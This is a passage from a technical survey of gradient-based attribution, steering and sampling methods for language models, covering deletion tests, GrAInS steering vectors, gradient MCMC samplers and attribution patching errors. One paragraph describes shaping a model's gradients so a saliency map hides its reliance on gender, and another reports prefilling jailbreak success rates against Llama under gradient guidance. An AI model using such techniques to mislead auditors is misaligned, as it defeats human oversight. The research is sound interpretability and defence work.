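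| Ranking | Deletion, Llama (higher is better) | Deletion, Mistral (higher is better) | Insertion, Llama (lower is better) | Insertion, Mistral (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.224 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| Gradient × input | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.302 | 0.152 | 0.143 |
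| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.150 | 0.162 |

Value Zeroing reruns the model with each token's representation zeroed and measures the effect, so it is a useful comparison for the gradients. In the deletion test, gradient × input achieved 62% of Value Zeroing's advantage over a random order on Llama and 50% on Mistral. Integrated gradients achieved only 26% and 31%, even though it took ten times as long as gradient × input.

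The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. On the film reviews, deleting tokens in the order given by integrated gradients changed fewer answers than deleting them at random, on both models. On the yes/no questions, all three gradient rankings beat Value Zeroing. One plausible reason is that a long review repeats its opinion many times, while a factual question often depends on one part of the passage. If a review contains ten negative phrases, deleting the top three may not change the model's answer.

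Redundancy would also explain why the gradients did so much better at insertion. A ranking's top tokens need to include only one of several sufficient clues to restore an answer, but nearly all of them to destroy it. Value Zeroing is not an upper limit in these tests, because it scores tokens one at a time and misses their interactions. Huang and Chan add that their test counts changed answers, while Value Zeroing is sensitive to any change in the output.

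The usefulness of a first-order estimate also depends on the output being measured. If a researcher measures the change in the whole next-token distribution as the KL divergence from the original, the gradient at the unedited text is zero for every token, because the divergence is at its minimum there. *Jacobian Scopes* points out that a first-order estimate is then useless, and instead uses the quadratic term, which it can compute from the logits and a single backward pass. In token-ablation tests on six language models and two datasets, its two scores for the whole distribution beat older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also adds curvature to its token scores, and reports better results than its competitors on both deletion and insertion. Both papers support the idea that curvature accounts for part of the error in plain gradient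 scores.

### Measuring the effects with fewer runs

Measuring each token's effect directly is slow on long texts. Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B on one film review and needed 0.63 seconds for gradient × input, 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients and 45.2 seconds for Value Zeroing.

*AttriBoT* speeds up the direct measurement of deletion effects instead of estimating them with a gradient. It reuses computations for the text before each deletion. It also tests whole paragraphs first, then only the sentences in promising ones, and it can run the tests on a smaller model from the same family. When sentences were removed from a question's context, the effects in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those in a 70-billion-parameter one, and the effects in a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Together, these shortcuts can make computing leave-one-out scores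 more than 300 times faster. The gradient norm, used as a baseline, did not offer a better balance of speed and accuracy.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of sentences from the context and fits a linear model that predicts the response's probability from which sentences remain. The linear model's weights are the scores. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only a few sentences usually matter. To check the scores, the paper removes new random sets of sentences, adds up the scores of those that remain, and computes the Spearman correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities. This is a harder test than leave-one-out, because the scores fail it if important sentences interact strongly.

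Such interactions may often be weak between sentences. *AttriBoT* found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. Cases like the riddle with two necessary clues would not fit this pattern, but they seem to be uncommon in that dataset.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses measured deletions as training data. Its method learns how much weight to give each attention head (a separate unit within an attention layer) when predicting the effect of removing part of a text. Once trained, it scores a new text without further deletions, and its predictions are about as good as those of methods that run many deletions for every text. This partly restores the case for using attention as a source of saliency scores, but only after it has been calibrated against measured effects.

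### Does deletion measure the right thing?

Deleting a token can produce text unlike the model's training data. If deleting "the" lowers the model's confidence, the cause may be the broken grammar rather than the importance of "the". A low saliency score for "the" would then look wrong in a deletion test even though it was accurate for the original sentence.

Zhao and Shan's test uses a gentler edit. It zeroes token embeddings at random, with probabilities that depend on the tokens' scores, instead of deleting tokens in a strict order. Huang and Chan found that the test favoured methods with high average scores, because these keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients about 18, and the random scores did better. When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same share, integrated gradients beat random scores on Llama-3.1-70B at identifying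 tokens that preserve the output (0.601 against 0.510). It was slightly worse than random at identifying tokens whose removal changes the output (0.366 against 0.377). The pattern resembles their insertion and deletion results, so hard deletions alone can't explain it. But as Huang and Chan acknowledge, zeroed embeddings don't occur in natural text either.

Shilpika and colleagues avoid artificial inputs by averaging over replacements. They compare the probability of the response given the actual prompt with its average probability over every token that could stand in the same place, weighting each replacement by its probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. A token's score is negative when plausible alternatives would, on average, have made the response more likely. The method has to try the whole vocabulary at every position, so it takes far more computation than deletion.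 In tests with seven prompts and six models of under 2 billion parameters, it usually beat or came close to the best of five other methods, including gradient × input.

Removing whole sentences is a simpler remedy, because the remaining text usually stays grammatical, and it also seems to give more reproducible results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of the same deletions in different models and found a median agreement score of 0.451 for sentences but only 0.168 for single words. The effect of deleting one word therefore depends heavily on the model, and a saliency map made with one model is weak evidence about another. Even a grammatical deletion can change more than intended. For example, the paper notes that deleting the question removes the task itself rather than a piece of evidence.

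The objection that deleting a token can produce unnatural text matters when a researcher wants to explain a model's answer to a normal sentence. It doesn't matter when a red-teamer wants to know how the model will respond to a particular edited prompt, since attackers can send broken sentences. In either case, the objection also applies to integrated gradients, whose path consists almost entirely of vectors that no text can produce.

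### Models with the same behaviour and different scores

Those vectors between tokens create another problem. Take two tokens again, with 1 for present and 0 for missing, and the function

f = x₁ + x₂ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

The last term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so it has no effect on any real text. Deleting either token lowers the output by 1. But when both tokens are present, gradient × input gives −5 for the first token and 1 for the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0 and 2. These scores add up to 2, as completeness requires, but the first token appears not to matter.

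*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* lists "implementation invariance" among the strengths of integrated gradients, meaning that functionally equivalent models get identical scores. This guarantee only covers models that agree at every possible embedding vector. In this example, f and the plain sum x₁ + x₂ agree on every text but get different scores because they differ at points between the texts. A developer could therefore, in principle, train a hiring model that relies on an applicant's gender and shape its gradients so that the saliency map shows nothing suspicious. The toy function doesn't show how hard this would be in a large language model. Deleting or replacing the relevant words would still reveal the dependence, because shaping the gradients this way doesn't change the model's behaviour on real text.

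Scores can also differ between models without any deception. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when input features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, while another may produce a model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking then has to change from run to run, unless it leaves the two features unordered.

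The paper's evidence on language models is preliminary and concerns attention scores, not gradients. In ten test sentences, 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs had an unstable order across fine-tuned variants of a model. When much larger random noise was added to the model's parameters, 88% did. The theorem limits what a researcher can infer from a single ranking about a family of similar models, but it does not prevent measuring what one particular model does when a token is missing.

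## Steering a model's output with input gradients

Researchers can use input gradients to change what a model writes as well as to explain it. One way is to find the most influential tokens in example prompts and build a steering vector from them. Another is to use the gradient to propose replacements for tokens in a draft. With the second method, researchers can run the model on each proposed text and reject the change if the estimate was wrong, but they usually use steering vectors without such a check.

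### How GrAInS builds a steering vector

The method in *GrAInS* starts from about 50 prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the preferred answer is factual and the other is misleading. The method scores the tokens of each prompt x by their influence on

f(x) = log P(preferred answer | x) − log P(dispreferred answer | x)

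It then builds and applies the vector in five steps:

1. Integrated gradients, with five steps from a baseline of zero or mask embeddings, give every token a signed score. A positive score means that the token favours the preferred answer.
2. In each prompt, the method picks the three tokens with the highest positive scores and the three with the most negative ones.
3. It replaces the three positive tokens with the baseline, reruns the model, and subtracts the new activation at the last position from the original one, in every layer. It does the same for the three negative tokens.
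4. In each layer, principal component analysis reduces the 50 differences for positive tokens to their main shared direction, v⁺, and those for negative tokens to v⁻. The steering vector is v = v⁺ − v⁻.
5. When the model answers new questions, the method adds λv to the activation h at every position and layer, and rescales the result to its old length: (h + λv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + λv‖. The number λ sets the strength.

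For example, if h = (3, 4) and λv = (2, 8), the sum is (5, 12). The sum has length 13 and h has length 5, so rescaling the sum to the length of h gives (1.92, 4.62).

The gradient only determines which six tokens to replace in each example prompt. The vector comes from measured changes in activations. Building a vector took 96 seconds on one graphics card, and using it slowed the models by less than 4%.

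Steering raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 34.2% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, from 51.2% to 61.0% on Toxigen (a test about toxic language) and from 68.0% to 70.9% on FaithEval, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied text. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.4, 7.1 and 4.9 points on the same tests.

Much of this improvement is possible without gradients. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds its vector from the difference between activations for desirable and undesirable answers, without selecting any tokens. It achieved 75% of GrAInS's average gain on Llama and 62% on Qwen. But CAA lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.3% to 51.5%, while GrAInS left it almost unchanged. The rescaling in step 5 accounts for some of this advantage, since removing it from GrAInS lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 3.6 points.

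### What the gains show about the attributions

The best evidence on the token scores is an experiment that changed how GrAInS chose its tokens and kept the rest of the method. These are the accuracies for Llama, in percent:

| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2 | 48.1 | 68.0 | 50.1 |
| Random choice | 38.5 | 52.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
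| Plain gradient | 41.7 | 55.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.4 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 59.8 |

Randomly chosen tokens produced 28% of the average gain achieved with tokens chosen by integrated gradients. That share falls to 20% using the unsteered Toxigen score from the main results, which is 3.1 points higher than the one here. The gradient-based scores therefore help identify which tokens to choose.

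The gains don't show how accurate the scores are, because averaging many examples can compensate for a poor ranking. Suppose replacing the right tokens shifts the activation by one unit in a useful direction, and replacing the wrong ones doesn't. Each of the 50 differences also contains one unit of noise in its own random direction. If the ranking finds the right tokens every time, the average difference has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the useful direction. If it finds them in only 20 of the 50 prompts, the similarity is still 0.94. The average is shorter in the second case, but researchers tune λ on separate questions and can choose a larger value to compensate.

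Accuracy can also change a lot even when the attributions stay the same. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, averaging the differences instead of taking their principal component lowered accuracy from 59.9% to 56.2%. Steering only the last token of the prompt lowered it to 53.9%, not far above the unsteered 51.4%. A researcher who tried only that version could have concluded that the token scores were almost useless.

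The table doesn't properly test the first-order estimate either. The paper's formula for the plain-gradient score doesn't multiply the gradient by the embedding or by the distance to a baseline, so the score doesn't estimate the effect of replacing a token. Gradient × input would have been a fairer comparison with integrated gradients.

A separate experiment tested the scores more directly by removing the tokens with the most extreme scores and measuring f again. Removing the most negative tokens substantially raised the model's preference for the factual answer, and removing the most positive ones lowered it. This is evidence that the top tokens' scores have the right signs as a group, but not that they are in the right order. A useful control would be to choose the tokens by their measured effects instead, which would show how much the gradient's errors reduce accuracy. With 50 short prompts,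 this would take only a few thousand forward passes.

Steering is better evidence about an attribution when it changes the same thing the attribution describes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) scores internal features of two small language models by gradient × activation. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into simpler parts. The gradient comes from a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in the model's last layer. Steering the highest-scoring feature generally changes the probe's output much more than steering the feature that correlates best with the concept. This supports the choice of the top feature, but the experiment steers features inside a network, not whole tokens at its input.

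### Using the gradient to propose token changes

Suppose a researcher wants film reviews that read like a language model's usual output but are all positive. The function f can be the sum of the text's log-probability under the model and a classifier's score for positive sentiment. A sampler should then produce each text x with a probability proportional to e^f(x). Texts with slightly lower f should still appear, but less often, unlike in a search for the text with the highest f.

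Calculating these probabilities exactly would require f for every possible text. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid this by starting from some text and repeatedly changing it at random, with rules that make each text appear in proportion to its probability in the long run. *Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces* (2017) describes a method that computes f for all neighbours of the current text, such as those that differ by one token, and favours those with a higher f. In the paper's simulations, this was 10 to 100 times more efficient than the alternatives on uneven target distributions. For text, however, each step would require a forward pass for every possible single-token replacement.

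Gibbs with Gradients, a method that Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, introduced, replaces those runs with first-order estimates. From the current text x, it proposes a neighbour x′ with probability

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(½ × first-order estimate of f(x′) − f(x))

The factor of ½ is a compromise between moving quickly to better texts and keeping a reasonable chance of moving back. The sampler then runs the model on x′ and accepts the change with probability

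min(1, exp(f(x′) − f(x)) × q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x))

This is the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance step. Its first factor uses the measured effect instead of the estimate. The second factor corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. If the sampler rejects the change, it keeps x and counts it as another sample. Each proposal takes one forward and one backward pass on the new text.

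### A proposal with a wrong estimate

Suppose a text has one position to fill and the vocabulary has three tokens. The current token is A, and the true values of f are 0 for A, −2 for B and +1 for C. The gradient at A wrongly makes B look best.

| Change | First-order estimate | Measured effect | Chance of proposal | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +4 | −2 | 73% | 5% |
| A to C | +2 | +1 | 27% | 100% |

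The sampler halves the estimates and applies softmax to get the chance of proposing each token, which for B is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73. To decide whether to accept B, it also needs the chance of proposing A from B. If the gradient at B gives estimates of +1 for A and +3 for C, that chance is 0.27. The sampler then accepts B with probability e⁻² × 0.27 / 0.73 = 0.05.

If the gradient at C gives the true changes, −1 for A and −3 for B, the chance of proposing A from C is 73%. The acceptance formula for C then gives e¹ × 0.73 / 0.27 = 7.4, which the minimum caps at 1.

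In the long run, this sampler produces A 26% of the time, B 3.5% and C 70.5%, exactly in proportion to e^f. Without the acceptance step, the same proposals would produce each token a third of the time, so B, the worst token, would appear almost ten times too often.

The acceptance step makes the long-run frequencies correct even if the gradient is poor, but the sampler can still be slow, because it may take a very long time to first propose a token whose effect the gradient badly underestimates. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022) gives an example with two points where the gradient is always zero, even though one point can be far more probable than the other. All the information about which point is more probable then comes from running the model.

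### Curvature and acceptance rates

Grathwohl and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much efficiency the approximation can cost. A sampler that uses gradients is at least c times as efficient per step, in a certain statistical sense, as one that measures every neighbour exactly, where

c = exp(−½ L D²)

First-order estimates fail when the gradient changes too much over a step. L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes, and D is the length of the longest allowed step. Replacing one token moves a one-hot vector by a distance of √2, so if each step replaces one token, the sampler is guaranteed at least a fraction c = e^(−L) of the exact sampler's efficiency. That is 67% if L is 0.4, but only 0.005% if L is 10. The actual drop in efficiency can be much smaller than this bound allows.

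Gibbs with Gradients changes one position at a time, which is slow for long texts. Zhang, Liu and Liu's discrete Langevin proposal uses one gradient to draw a new token for every position at once. At each position, it takes half of the first-order estimate of each replacement's gain, subtracts a penalty for changing the token, and applies softmax. If tokens are one-hot vectors, the penalty is 1/α for every replacement, where α is the step size. With α = 0.5, a replacement needs an estimated gain of 4 to be as likely as keeping the current token.

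Drawing all the positions independently ignores how the changes affect each other. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) notes that linear approximations like these can't account for second-order interactions. The sampler might change "not good" to "very bad" because each replacement looked helpful on its own. The acceptance step would then measure the effect of both changes together.

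On an Ising model (a model from physics, here a grid of 25 two-valued variables), the discrete Langevin proposal changed six variables per step on average and had an acceptance rate of 52%. A version of Gibbs with Gradients that changed up to six variables per step had an acceptance rate of 43% and needed six times the computation. But f is quadratic in an Ising model, and the interactions in this one were weak, so this was an easy case for the approximation.

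Sampling this way is much harder with language models. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini et al., 2023) states that the first-order estimate has such large errors for distant embeddings that using it over the whole vocabulary leads to an acceptance rate near zero. The paper therefore adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new embeddings, which raises the acceptance rate but restricts the sampler to smaller moves. The version of the sampler that can change every position at once started from random text and at first proposed several changes at a time. Once sentences began to form, it proposed at most one change at a time, and about 15% of its proposals changed nothing.

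### Text samplers with the wrong distribution

Du and colleagues also showed that three earlier gradient-based text samplers don't sample from the distribution they are meant to:

- COLD moves through a continuous space that includes vectors between tokens. It samples from a distribution over all of those vectors, which can be very different from the distribution over real texts.
- MuCoLa takes a noisy gradient step and then moves to the nearest token embedding. The gradients at the embeddings don't determine the values of f there, so they can't determine how often each text should appear.
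- *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) divides the embedding space into regions, one around each token. It assumes that all regions have the same volume by a certain measure, which is unrealistic for real language models.

Du and colleagues first used a toy language with two tokens, for which they could calculate the correct distribution. COLD's distribution was far from it, and MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but never matched it. They then sampled texts from GPT-2 and compared the texts' average log-probability with that of 2,000 texts the model had generated normally. Their own two samplers, which include the acceptance step, converged to the correct value, while MuCoLa converged to a wrong one.

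Replacing the acceptance step with very small steps is impractical. If f is quadratic, the error in the distribution shrinks to zero as the step size does, but Du and colleagues prove that the time to reach that distribution grows exponentially.

Correct sampling also improved the text. Du and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on restaurant reviews and asked for reviews of seven types of food. MuCoLa produced the requested type 58% of the time, with a perplexity of 33, while a combination of the two corrected samplers did so 99% of the time, with a perplexity of 5.2. Lower perplexity means the text is more likely under the language model. These results show that correcting the estimates helps, but not how good the estimates were before correction, since all of these samplers used gradients.

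### Gradient-free proposals

Zhang, Liu and Liu did compare gradient-based and gradient-free proposals on text. They hid a quarter of the words in 20 sentences and sampled replacements with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. Plain Gibbs sampling redraws one word at a time from BERT's own probabilities. These are the results for the smaller of two BERT models:

| Sampler | Overlap with real text (higher is better) | Overlap between samples (lower means more variety) |
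|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, no gradient | 23.8 | 86.8 |
| Gibbs with Gradients | 22.8 | 82.0 |
| Discrete Langevin, no acceptance step | 21.8 | 72.4 |
| Discrete Langevin, with acceptance step | 21.9 | 72.6 |

The gradient-based samplers produced more varied sentences, but the gradient-free sampler's sentences overlapped slightly more with real text. With the larger BERT model, Gibbs with Gradients had the most overlap. Zhang, Liu and Liu attribute the variety to changing all the words at once, which helps when no single replacement fits the sentence, so the variety isn't evidence that the gradient estimates were accurate. The acceptance step made little difference here, though 50 sampling steps may have been too few for a bias to show.

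Such scores can't show whether a sampler is correct. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* makes this point about a different kind of text generator, for which better likelihood or perplexity doesn't imply correct sampling. Scores can also conflict with each other. In *Gradient-based Discrete Sampling with Automatic Cyclical Scheduling* (2024), the proposed method's text had worse perplexity than the discrete Langevin sampler's, but a grammar classifier accepted it more often.

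Gradient-free proposals are a natural choice for text because a language model can suggest plausible words directly. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) considers Gibbs with Gradients for text generation but calls the idea "very ambitious" and uses BERT to propose words instead. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (2021) also proposes words with a masked language model. It reports that the text is poor without the acceptance step, so proposals from a language model need correcting too. In *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), the language model rewrites everything after a random position, and the chance of accepting the rewrite depends on how much it changes the reward model's score.

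### Partial checks on the gradient's choices

Some newer methods use gradient proposals but replace the acceptance step with a simpler check. In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) take one discrete Langevin step from a draft and accept every token it suggests. The language model then rewrites the draft, favoring words whose embeddings are close to those of the suggested tokens, instead of inserting those tokens directly. After several rounds, the method keeps the draft that best meets the goal. For positive sentiment, two independent classifiers gave its texts average scores of 0.89 and 0.98, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 for BOLT, an earlier method that adjusts continuous vectors.

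In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) insert a token wherever the language model is very uncertain about the next word. They choose the token using the gradient of a reward model, and the language model continues from there. After a few attempts, they keep the continuation with the highest measured reward. They describe the token gradients as noisy, and they found that sampling tokens from the gradient's probabilities often produced incoherent text, so they always take the most probable token.

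Gradient guidance was tested against attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against the unprotected Llama-3.1-8B model, 34.3% when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, and 26.2% with gradient guidance. In a separate comparison, removing gradient guidance raised the success rate from 26% to 38%.

But removing the guidance also removed the inserted tokens. A random or fixed token at the same uncertain positions might also have interrupted the harmful answer, and the comparison can't rule this out. The printed selection formula favours the token with the lowest reward gradient, which a first-order estimate predicts would reduce the reward most. This is probably a misprint, but if the code has the same sign, the benefit can't come from accurate estimates.

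Measuring each result's reward and keeping the best one protects against bad proposals, but unlike the acceptance step, it doesn't produce texts in the right proportions. GrAInS doesn't check individual tokens in either way. Researchers can measure the accuracy of the finished vector, but a token that the gradient selected by mistake still contributes to that vector.

A full acceptance step can also help to evaluate gradients, because every proposal produces a first-order estimate and a measured effect for the same token edit, and the two can be compared directly from the sampler's log. The acceptance rate alone is a poor summary of this data because it also depends on the reverse proposals and on how far the sampler tries to move. The logged edits would not be a random sample, since the sampler mostly proposes edits with high estimates, but those are the edits that matter most to an attacker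 or a red-teamer.

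## Attribution patching and its measured errors

Attribution patching estimates how much each component of a model contributes to a behaviour. Researchers can check each estimate by running the model again, and several groups have done this for thousands of components. Researchers can often use the estimates to identify the most important components, but the estimate for a particular component can be several times too small.

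### Patching one component

Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one name or token. One pair in *AtP*, by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, begins "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar". The first prompt continues "Michael gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Jessica". The second continues "Ashley gave a drink to" and has a different answer. To measure how much one component contributes to the answer "Jessica", a researcher takes four steps:

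1. Run the model on the second prompt and store the component's activation, a′.
2. Run the model on the first prompt and record the log-probability of "Jessica".
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation a with a′ and let the later layers respond.
4. Subtract the log-probability in step 2 from the one in step 3.

If M is the log-probability as a function of this one activation, then

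measured effect = M(a′) − M(a)

Attribution patching skips step 3 and uses the gradient of M at a:

first-order estimate = gradient × (a′ − a)

For an activation with many entries, the multiplication is a dot product. If the component is the embedding of the changed token, this is the formula for a token edit, and activation patching is the same as making the edit. A patch deeper in the network usually reproduces only part of the edit's effect, and researchers use this to find where in the model the name matters.

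Attribution patching saves more computation when there are more components to measure. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so patching each one separately takes 144 extra forward passes for each pair of prompts. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, as Kramár and colleagues point out. In either model, attribution patching scores all of these components with two forward passes and one backward pass.

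Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, putting activations from the first prompt into a run on the second. The results can differ when, for example, either of two heads can supply the name on its own. Overwriting one head in the first prompt then barely changes the answer, but restoring either one in the second prompt brings the answer back. Researchers therefore can't check an estimate for one direction against a measurement in the other.

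### Circuit claims and rankings

A circuit claim is a claim that a small set of components, connected in a particular way, produces a behaviour. In 2023, for example, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 Small for naming who receives a drink in a sentence. It includes "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name when the model is about to write it.

To find a circuit automatically, researchers rank components or connections by the size of their effects and keep those above a cutoff. An error in a single estimate can move a component across the cutoff. If it is wrongly dropped, any later account of how the circuit works will leave it out.

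### A weak correlation and a good result

The early evidence seemed to conflict. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used first-order estimates to score edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later one. They compared the method with ACDC, a slower algorithm that removes edges and reruns the model to see which ones matter. The tests covered three tasks for which people had already worked out circuits by hand:

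- the name task
- Greater-Than, in which the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a later year
- a docstring task, in which a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function.

Syed and colleagues scored each method with a measure equivalent to the chance that a random edge from the known circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. Attribution patching did best on the first two tasks, and one version of ACDC did best on the docstring task. But when they compared attribution patching's estimates with measured effects, R² was only 0.27.

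This is partly because these results come from different tasks. The R² was measured on the docstring task, where attribution patching was not the best method. On the other two tasks, measuring every edge would have taken too much computation.

A ranking can also separate circuit edges from the rest even if R² is low. Suppose three circuit edges have measured effects of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and estimates of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4. Three other edges have measured effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0 and estimates of 0.1, 0 and 0.05. R² is about 0.12, mainly because of the estimate of 2.0, but every circuit edge has a higher estimate than any edge outside the circuit. Scores on the name task partly fit this pattern. Circuit edges tended to have scores further from zero, and only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

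Finally, the target was circuits that people had found by hand, rather than measured effects. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect. If a circuit is wrong, exact measurements could score worse than estimates.

Syed and colleagues conclude from a best-fit slope of 0.53 that the estimates are about twice as large as the measured effects, but the slope alone doesn't show this. In a least-squares fit, R² is the product of the two slopes from predicting each variable from the other. The reverse slope would be about 0.51, and by the same reasoning the estimates would be half as large as the measured effects. Both slopes are low because the correlation is weak. The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outlying edges. When they moved the activation gradually from a to a′, the effect grew quickly and then levelled off, so the initial gradient predicted too large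 a change.

### How the estimate misses components

If a researcher measures the top candidates directly, overestimates do little harm, but an underestimate can keep an important component from ever being tested. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for important components with low estimates in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and found two common causes of these underestimates.

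The first is saturated attention, which leaves the gradient close to zero. In one test with prompts about which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, many of the components that the estimate missed were queries and keys, the vectors that determine a head's attention weights. Patching them often changed those weights a great deal, as expected if saturation caused the misses.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4, so the total is +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 25%, the estimated total is zero and attribution patching misses the component.

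Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on three neurons with badly underestimated effects. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of about 9% in the indirect effect is enough to bring the estimate to zero, if the direct and total effects have the same sign. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation can't explain its underestimated effect.

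Cancellation depends heavily on the prompts, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates over many prompt pairs reduces the problem. The missed components were also a small minority. Testing components in the order attribution patching ranked them found those with the largest measured effects in fewer runs than any other approach in the study, except improved versions of the same method. Attribution patching worked only somewhat less well when the two prompts were unrelated text.

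### Errors for the most important heads

Zhang and Wang measured the errors in June 2026. Their main metric, the top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error for the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of measured effects across all heads. They measured effects on the log-probability of the correct next token.

For the name task they swapped names. For Greater-Than and for factual prompts, they replaced the token at the third position with a random one from the vocabulary. These are the errors of uncorrected attribution patching:

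| Model | Name task | Greater-Than | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18% | 44% | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | not reported | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not reported | not reported | 61% |

The errors show no clear trend with model size. The 7% for Gemma is doubtful, because Zhang and Wang note that the Greater-Than task needs a two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers.

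An error of 60% or 70% may be little better than having no estimate. If the five largest effects were 100%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the range, guessing zero for all five would give a mean error of 72%. The name task had much smaller errors, perhaps because one name resembles another more than a random token resembles the word it replaces. But the tasks differ in other ways, so the table can't show whether that is the reason.

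Curvature may not explain all of the error on factual prompts. Integrated gradients along the path from a to a′ should match the measured effect with enough points. With ten points, they removed 82% of the error for GPT-2 on the name task, but only 7% to 23% on factual prompts in the three models tested. Either the output changes too abruptly for ten points to capture, or the two calculations didn't measure quite the same thing.

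### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang found that researchers can't identify bad estimates by looking at the component itself, such as by checking whether a neuron's activation function bends sharply or runs straight around its current input.

Let f be the neuron's activation function, z its input, and N everything that the network does with the neuron's output. The final score is N(f(z)), and its curvature with respect to z is

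N′ × f″ + N″ × (f′)²

The local curvature, f″, appears only in the first term, multiplied by a slope N′ that differs from neuron to neuron. The second term comes from the later layers. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was 0.04. The two quantities have different units, which makes the ratio hard to interpret but doesn't affect the correlation. Using local curvature to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%, far larger than those of the uncorrected estimates.

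Saturated attention is therefore only one possible source of error in an estimate. A head may respond almost linearly while a much later layer does not.

### Small and large components

The size of the error depends heavily on the kind of component. For attention heads, the median relative error over all heads and prompts was only 4% to 7%, depending on the model. The errors for the top five heads were usually much larger, so the estimates are least accurate for many of the heads that matter most. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) also found that a few components caused most of the error in a GPT-2 example, with four accounting for 80% of the total.

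For neurons, the median error was 33% to 35% when Zhang and Wang patched the input to the activation function and 4% to 6% when they patched its output, which leaves out the function's own curve. The error was higher for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, at 42% to 45%, and for the output of a whole feed-forward layer in Qwen, at 46%. *RelP* (2025) also reports that its alternative to the gradient improves estimates most for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs.

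Sparse autoencoder features are at the other extreme, since each is a small part of the residual stream. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2, estimated and measured effects had a correlation above 0.999. This fits the Taylor expansion, which is more accurate for small changes, because patching one feature usually changes the residual stream much less than patching all of it. The estimates therefore tend to be worst where they save the least computation, since a model has only a few dozen layers and a researcher can measure them all.

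### From errors to rankings

Zhang and Wang compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 (about 68% of pairs in the right order) for Pythia-410M on the name task to 0.72 (86%) for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts.

The best ranking came from a test with a top-5 error of 52% and the worst from one with 22%, so a researcher can't infer the quality of a ranking from the size of the errors.

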